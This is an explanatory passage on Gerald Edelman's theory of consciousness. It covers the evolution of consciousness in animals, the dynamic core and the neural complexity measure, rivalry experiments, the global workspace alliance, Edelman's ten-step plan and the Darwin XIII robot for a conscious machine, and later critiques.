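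In 2005 Edelman put the date at 250 or perhaps 225 million years ago, though he warned that he could not be exact. He placed it when reptiles were giving rise to birds on one side and mammals on the other, and tied it to a great expansion of the thalamus and its circuits with the cortex. The change of date matters more than he suggested, because the ancestors of mammals separated from those of reptiles and birds somewhat more than 300 million years ago. The earlier date is close to a common ancestor that could have passed consciousness on to both mammals and birds, but snakes and lizards descend from the same ancestor and would presumably have inherited it too. The later date falls after the split, so consciousness must have evolved at least twice if that date is right.

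If consciousness evolved twice, it could have evolved in other brains too, and a search for mammalian anatomy could miss it. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes* gives the example of the hippocampal formation, which does similar work in mammals and birds despite great differences in structure. In 2005, Edelman's son David Edelman, with Bernard Baars and Anil Seth, concluded that there was a strong case for consciousness in birds and that the case for cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, remained open. In 2021, Robyn Crook found that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had felt the effects of an acid injection, and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic after the injection. This is more than a reflex, because the animals changed their later choices of place, but it doesn't show that an octopus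 combines its perceptions into a scene.

Edelman used a lobster and a dog to illustrate successive stages, and denied that the dog has any concept of itself. Monserrat finds these stages too rigid. In his view, a dog has a representation of its master and some image of itself, and evolution probably moved gradually from one stage to the next.

### Feelings before scenes

The Australian physiologist Derek Denton argued instead, in *The Primordial Emotions* (2006), that consciousness began with thirst, hunger, pain and the need for air, states that arise in old parts of the brain and compel an animal to act, and that awareness of the surroundings came later. Denton's group had scanned the brains of ten men made thirsty by an infusion of concentrated salt solution, then scanned them again after they wetted their mouths and after they drank. Thirst coincided with activity in the midbrain and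 other deep regions, but also in the front and back of the cingulate cortex. The study therefore doesn't distinguish between the two theories, because Edelman had already assigned the cingulate cortex a role in matching the world to the body's needs.

The neuroscientist Björn Merker offered a more direct challenge in 2007. He described children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of the cerebral cortex before birth. He spent a week with five families and saw the children smile, laugh, and show preferences for particular people, toys and tunes. He concluded that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without the cortex. Some cortex usually survives in these children, but Merker pointed out that it is often visual cortex, even though the children tend to hear better than they see.

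Blindsight is the best reply to Merker. In people with blindsight, the visual pathways of the midbrain still work, yet they report no sight. Purposeful responses can therefore occur without awareness, and a child who cannot speak may be responding in that way. But blindsight concerns only vision, so it gives no reason to think that a child without a cortex cannot feel pleasure or distress, and laughter at a favourite tune is at least some evidence that the child can. It is still plausible that a unified scene requires Edelman's loop, but he had less reason to claim that every feeling does.

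A similar dispute continues over emotion. In *The Affective Core of the Self*, Bonn (2017) defends a model that roots the self in structures below the cortex. Bonn is arguing against Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown, who reserve the word "emotion" for experiences involving human-like self-reflection. Edelman's distinction between two kinds of consciousness is useful here because it allows an animal to be frightened without knowing that it is frightened.

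Many scientists now think consciousness is possible in far more animals than Edelman listed in 1992. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) finds strong support for consciousness in other mammals and birds. It also finds "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, insects and crustaceans such as lobsters. Three of its organizers, Kristin Andrews, Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo, argued in *Science* in 2025 that researchers should look for many behavioural and neural markers rather than wait for agreement on one theory. As of 2026 there is no agreed test for consciousness. The evidence for fish and insects is much weaker than the evidence for birds. It gives people reason to be careful in how they treat these animals, but it does not show that they are conscious.

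## Later versions of the theory and the plan for a conscious machine

The loop of fibres that Edelman described in 1989, which connects value-category memory to the sensory maps, remains intact in deep sleep. The neurons at both ends still fire, yet the sleeper experiences little or nothing. Anatomy alone therefore cannot explain why people are conscious at some times and not at others. Edelman took up this problem with Giulio Tononi in the 1990s.

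In *Consciousness and complexity* (1998), Tononi and Edelman started from two properties of experience. Every conscious scene is unified, so nobody can experience the left half of a view separately from the right half. Each scene is also one of an enormous number that the same person could have experienced within a fraction of a second. Tononi and Edelman argued that the brain activity behind consciousness must be both unified and highly varied. In a summary in The Swartz Foundation's *Toward Animal Models of Attention and Consciousness*, Tononi attributes consciousness to interactions among groups of neurons that are both integrated and specialized, rather than to any property of brain cells as such.

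They named this activity the dynamic core. It is a cluster of neuronal groups, mostly in the thalamocortical system, that for a few hundred milliseconds interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. The core is a process rather than a place, so a group of neurons in the visual cortex may belong to it at one moment and drop out at the next while continuing to fire. Reentry holds the core together, and the exchange between memory and perception continues within it.

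The requirement of variety explains why people lose consciousness in generalized seizures and deep sleep, even though brain activity in both states is widely coordinated. In a generalized seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire together, and the brain is more active than usual. In deep sleep, neurons across the cortex alternate together between firing and silence. In both states, the brain has few distinct patterns available to it.

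### A measure of unity and variety

Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had already devised a way to measure this combination. They called it neural complexity, and the publication list of The Neurosciences Institute, which Edelman founded and directed, dates it to 1994. The measure uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state of one part of a system reduces uncertainty about another part. For a system of n elements, one takes every subset of k elements and calculates the mutual information between that subset and all the remaining elements. One averages the results for each k, then adds the averages from k = 1 to k = n/2:

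C = Σ ⟨MI(subset of size k; the rest)⟩, for k = 1, …, n/2

For example, in a system of four units with three equally likely states each, a single unit carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information. If the units are independent, the system has 81 possible states but no unity, because no subset carries any information about the rest. Its complexity is therefore 0.

Now suppose that all four units are copies of one another, a case that resembles a seizure. Knowing the state of any one unit gives 1.585 bits of information about the other three. Knowing the state of any pair also gives only 1.585 bits about the other pair, because the whole system has just three possible states. The complexity is the sum of the two averages, 3.17 bits.

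In a third system, two units take independent values a and b, and the others take the values a + b and a + 2b, modulo 3, so that the result is always 0, 1 or 2. Any two units now determine the other two. A single unit still shares 1.585 bits with the remaining three, but a pair shares 3.17 bits with the other pair, so the complexity is 4.75 bits. No unit carries information about any other single unit, and the dependence appears only in larger parts of the system. Tononi and Edelman thought the core needed this combination of local difference and overall unity.

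Four dice-like units with this arrangement would not be conscious, so high complexity cannot be sufficient for consciousness. Complexity is also impossible to calculate exactly for a brain, since a system of only 100 elements has more than 10²⁹ subsets to consider. But experimenters have tested the underlying idea in other ways. In 2013 Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues, including Tononi, stimulated people's brains with a magnetic pulse and measured the complexity of the electrical response. The response was more complex in people who were awake than in those in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This is good evidence that widespread and varied activity accompanies consciousness, although it does not show that such activity is enough to produce it.

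### Two images, one percept

Edelman and Tononi's group also looked for the core in people who were awake. They used binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different image and the viewer sees only one at a time, switching between them every few seconds. In the first experiment, published in 1998, seven people viewed a red vertical grating through one eye and a blue horizontal grating through the other. Each grating flickered at its own frequency. A magnetoencephalograph, an array of 148 sensors around the head, recorded the brain's weak magnetic fields at each frequency while the subjects reported which grating they saw.

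Both gratings flickered throughout, so any change in the brain's response had to come from the brain and not the screen. When the subject saw a grating, the response at its frequency typically grew stronger at many sensors, including some over the occipital, temporal and frontal cortex. In a further analysis, published in 1999, the group compared signals from pairs of widely separated sensors. The signals became markedly more coherent at the frequency of the perceived grating, both within and between hemispheres.

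So awareness of an image accompanied coordinated activity over much of the cortex, as the core hypothesis predicts. But a stronger signal spreading forward from the visual areas could also make distant sites more coherent without reentry. Having viewers report what they saw may have added to the effect at the front of the brain. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues tracked rivalry through people's eye movements and found that much of the frontal activity disappeared when viewers did not have to report.

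### Feelings that cause nothing

By 2003 Edelman was using the core to explain qualia. In passages quoted in Closer to Truth's *Edelman's Neural Darwinism and Reentrant Neural Circuitry*, he identified qualia with the discriminations the core makes possible, and held that differences between qualia correspond to differences in neural structure and activity. He and Tononi had argued in 2000 that the quality of seeing red depends on the state of the whole core, since seeing red rules out all the other experiences the person might be having. Edelman called the step from core activity to experience a "phenomenal transform", and he still held that experience had no effects of its own.

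The neurologist Adam Zeman, reviewing *Wider than the Sky* for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in 2004, objected that Edelman seemed to be both an epiphenomenalist and a property dualist. A property dualist thinks the conscious properties of brain states differ in kind from their physical properties. Zeman doubted that Edelman would be comfortable with either description.

The first label fits, since Edelman repeated in 2011, with Joseph Gally and Bernard Baars, that "consciousness itself is not causal", in a passage that a reader quotes on Conscious Entities' *A unified theory of consciousness* (2011). Whether he was a property dualist depends on which of his statements one takes as basic. A monkey that can tell ripe fruit from unripe will pick the ripe fruit, so a discrimination has effects. If qualia are the core's discriminations, they have effects too, and Edelman is a materialist,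 as Closer to Truth classifies him. If qualia are something further that the discriminations entail, they may have no effects, but then Zeman's charge of dualism is hard to avoid. Edelman wanted qualia to be identical with discriminations and also to cause nothing, but these two claims are inconsistent.

Another reader of Conscious Entities asked how people could talk about qualia if qualia have no effects. Edelman could answer that the neural activity causes the talk, and that the talk is accurate because this activity never occurs without the experience. Reports of pain would then be reliable, but the painfulness would still not help cause them. *The causal efficacy of consciousness* (2026) argues instead that qualia influence later neural processing, although they exert no physical force. This avoids Edelman's difficulty but leaves open what qualia physically are.

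Edelman thought people were asking too much. He compared the privacy of experience with the fact that physics has not explained why there is something rather than nothing, and noted that physicists carry on anyway. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the host of Closer to Truth, likes the comparison but points out that the question about existence may concern how something came about, whereas the question about consciousness concerns what something is now.

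### The union with the global workspace

Baars had developed the global workspace theory of consciousness in the 1980s. He proposed that many specialized processes work unconsciously and compete for access to a workspace of very limited capacity. Whatever enters the workspace becomes conscious because it is then available to all the other processes. In *Biology of Consciousness*, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) argued that this theory and the dynamic core were closely related. The workspace explains how a mind with a vast memory can be conscious of so little at once, and the core supplies a biological mechanism for the workspace. No central controller decides what enters. *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness* says that Edelman, Gally and Baars interpreted the competition for access as quasi-Darwinian.

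Conscious Entities reports that the 2011 paper gives special importance to the intralaminar nuclei of the thalamus. People can remain conscious after losing substantial parts of the cortex, but these small nuclei, which send fibres to all areas of the cortex, appear to be crucial. This is compatible with the core hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the nuclei might only keep the cortex awake.

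Edelman and his co-authors suggested that animals benefit from a single focus of attention because one piece of information can then quickly reach many systems. Conscious Entities gives a simpler reason: an animal with several plans of action at once would be in trouble. It also questions whether selection without central control could produce a coherent stream of thought, since Darwinian evolution produced many diverging species. The doubt is reasonable, but Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) partly answer it in *Global Workspace Dynamics*. They argue that animals face constant pressure to resolve ambiguities quickly, and that the workspace lets scattered, specialized systems settle on one interpretation.

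The alliance was odd because Baars had drawn his analogy from computer systems in which specialist programs share results on a common "blackboard", while Edelman had spent decades arguing that the brain is not a computer. One reader of Conscious Entities asked whether a Google server centre, with its countless feedback loops, would count as a conscious workspace. Edelman's theory gives a reason to say no, since he and his co-authors insisted on the interaction of brain, body and world, and a server centre has no body whose needs could make one signal matter more than another.

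### Why Edelman thought a machine could be conscious

Edelman denied that brains work with "logic and a clock", in a phrase Seth recalls, but he never thought consciousness needed a special substance. If consciousness results from selection, value and reentry in a creature that acts in the world, engineers who reproduced those processes might produce it too.

Edelman thought the way to build a conscious machine was through brain-based devices, robots whose simulated nervous systems follow the anatomy of real ones and learn by acting in a real environment. He already spoke of relating these devices to a conscious artifact in the interview recorded in July 2005. Ten years earlier, in 1995, he and George Reeke had published a chapter on the prospects for conscious artifacts.

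His colleague Jeffrey Krichmar recalls that Edelman had been reluctant to try. According to Krichmar (2021), in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, this changed in 2006, when Krichmar returned from a conference in Bristol and described the state of research on machine consciousness. At the institute's weekly "Build A Brain" meeting later that day, Edelman announced that the time had come to build a conscious artifact. He then listed ten steps without notes, and Krichmar wrote them down:

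1. Reentrant architecture, linking groups of simulated neurons.
2. A thalamocortical system capable of supporting a dynamic core. The institute was already building detailed models that showed the rhythms of sleep and waking.
3. Value systems that signal such things as hunger, fear and reward.
4. A phenotype, meaning a body. Edelman wanted it to be compliant, like living tissue, and to sense its own position, which he thought would lead to a notion of self.
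5. Motor control, in which the device compares a copy of each command with the sensations that follow. Edelman also wanted a model of the basal ganglia, which select actions and put them in sequence, because he thought that ordering actions was a first step towards syntax.
6. Generalization in learning and memory. The institute's models of the hippocampus could not transfer what they had learned from one task to another.
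7. Communication, by which one device would report its state and intentions to another before either had language.
8. Thought. Krichmar's notes give no details, but he guesses that Edelman meant imagination and mental simulation.
9. Language rooted in a body and a sense of self, which Krichmar takes to mean much more than passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse like a human.
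10. Kindergarten, a course of teaching by a caretaker. Edelman thought that consciousness depended on an individual's experience, so designers could not install everything at the start.

Edelman added practical notes on computing power and the minimum number of neurons. He said any sensor would do, but the device needed a sense of touch.

The list follows the theory closely and shares one of its problems. A device might acquire primary consciousness somewhere in the first six steps, but it could not report anything until the seventh. Researchers also could not rely on the reasoning Edelman applied to animals, whose nervous systems share an origin with ours. A robot's brain resembles a human one only where its designers chose to copy it, and they might have left out whatever consciousness requires.

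The plan also narrows Edelman's objection to computers. His robots' nervous systems were programs running on ordinary machines. If one of those robots became conscious, a suitable program connected to a body would have been enough to do the brain's part in producing consciousness. He could still deny that a program without a body or a history would be conscious, but he could not claim that digital computation is the wrong kind of process.

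### A robot that rotates images

After Krichmar left the institute in 2008, Edelman and others began serious work on the project. The 2011 paper proposed a possible benchmark, which Conscious Entities describes as clear signs that a machine could rotate a mental image or hold a simulation. *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience* (McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that did something of this kind. Edelman, who had died two years earlier, was a co-author.

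The task came from an experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler. They asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, and found that the time people took increased in proportion to the angle between the two views, as if they were turning the object in their minds. The robot, Darwin XIII, was a humanoid 50 cm high with a camera in its head and a simulated nervous system of 20,359 neurons. It saw a wooden shape, waited behind a blind, and then saw either the same shape or its mirror image, with each step lasting one second. Each shape could appear in four orientations. If the two shapes matched, the robot had to reach out and touch a panel.

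The group first taught Darwin XIII to respond to identical views, using simulated dopamine as a reward signal. At this stage, it treated rotated views of the same shape as different. It then watched each shape turn anticlockwise in four steps, five times over, and one of its networks learned the sequence. The group then switched off all learning and tested five versions of the robot that differed in their detailed wiring. These versions answered correctly in 294 of 320 trials, including 154 of the 160 in which the shapes matched.

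The robot succeeded because one network held the first view in memory while another ran through the learned sequence, starting from the second view. When the two patterns matched, a decision network triggered the arm. A larger angle meant more steps, so the response took longer, as it did in Shepard and Metzler's subjects. The network also passed through the intermediate views, and most of the neurons active during the task had also been active when the robot simply looked at the shapes.

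McKinstry and colleagues do not claim that Darwin XIII was conscious, or even that it rotated images as a person does. It had learned only two shapes, could turn them in only one direction, and could not rotate a new one. A person can turn an imagined object whichever way is shorter, but Darwin XIII had to go three-quarters of the way round to undo a quarter turn. Because a fairly small network can show signs of mental rotation by replaying a learned sequence, passing this benchmark is weak evidence that a machine is conscious.

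In 2021 Krichmar judged that nobody had adequately completed any of the ten steps, let alone combined them. He also said that AI systems of the time were limited in generalization and lifelong learning.

### Where the theory stands

The best-known descendant of the dynamic core is Tononi's integrated information theory, presented in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004). His research centre now lists the 1998 paper he wrote with Edelman under that theory. Tononi kept the idea that consciousness is both unified and varied but measured this differently. The earlier measure, neural complexity, averages over many ways of dividing a system, whereas his measure, Φ, depends on the division across which the parts affect each other least. Φ is also based on how the parts affect each other when perturbed, rather than on observed correlations.

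The two theories soon diverged. Value and memory are essential to Edelman's account of how consciousness arose, but a system can have a high Φ without either. *An information integration theory of consciousness* treats consciousness as a fundamental, graded quantity and concludes that it should be possible to build conscious artifacts. But Tononi and Christof Koch later argued that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. On that view, Edelman's group could never have made a robot like Darwin XIII conscious by extending its program.

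In 2025 a large collaboration published a direct test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, using brain recordings from 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both. The study did not test Edelman's theory, but it weakens any claim that the 2011 union joined his dynamic core to an established theory.

Later work mostly uses parts of Edelman's theory rather than the whole. A&O's *Consciousness*, a teaching page, lists the dynamic core and neural Darwinism as separate theories, although Edelman regarded them as one. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* (2024) groups reentry with predictive processing as one of four principal types of theory. Reentry is the most widely adopted part. *Qualia Could Arise from Information Processing in Local Cortical Networks* (2013) credits Edelman with first proposing it as a basis for conscious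 perception and lists Victor Lamme among those who adopted it. Lamme, however, thinks that recurrent activity within the sensory cortex can be enough, without the value-category memory that Edelman required. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* (2025) still treats top-down reentrant signalling as a promising idea, but criticises theories for rarely specifying how any neural process produces experience.

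Others have found reentry too abstract to test. *Towards neuro-inspired symbolic models of cognition* (2017) grants that reentry inspired several robots, but argues that it is hard to connect with experimental results and that nobody has observed the neural phenomena behind it. The claim that nobody has observed them goes too far, given the evidence from synchrony between the hemispheres. But the paper is right that reentry is hard to connect with results, because experiments such as those on rivalry have not separated it from other explanations of coherent activity.

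Seth has moved away from the optimism of Edelman, his former mentor, about conscious machines. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, he challenged the assumption that computation is sufficient for consciousness and argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He considers conscious AI unlikely if AI development continues on its current path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Edelman would have agreed that bodies and needs matter, but he thought designers could supply machines with them.

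Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and Mac Shine assessed large language models in 2023 by standards close to Edelman's, though not as a test of his theory. They argued that these systems lack animals' embodied contact with the world, important features of the thalamocortical system, and anything like the evolution and development of a living creature. Language models have in effect reversed Edelman's roadmap, acquiring fluent language without first having a body or a value system of the kind he described. Edelman thought that language adds to a primary consciousness that must already exist, so by his criteria their fluency is not evidence of higher-order consciousness.
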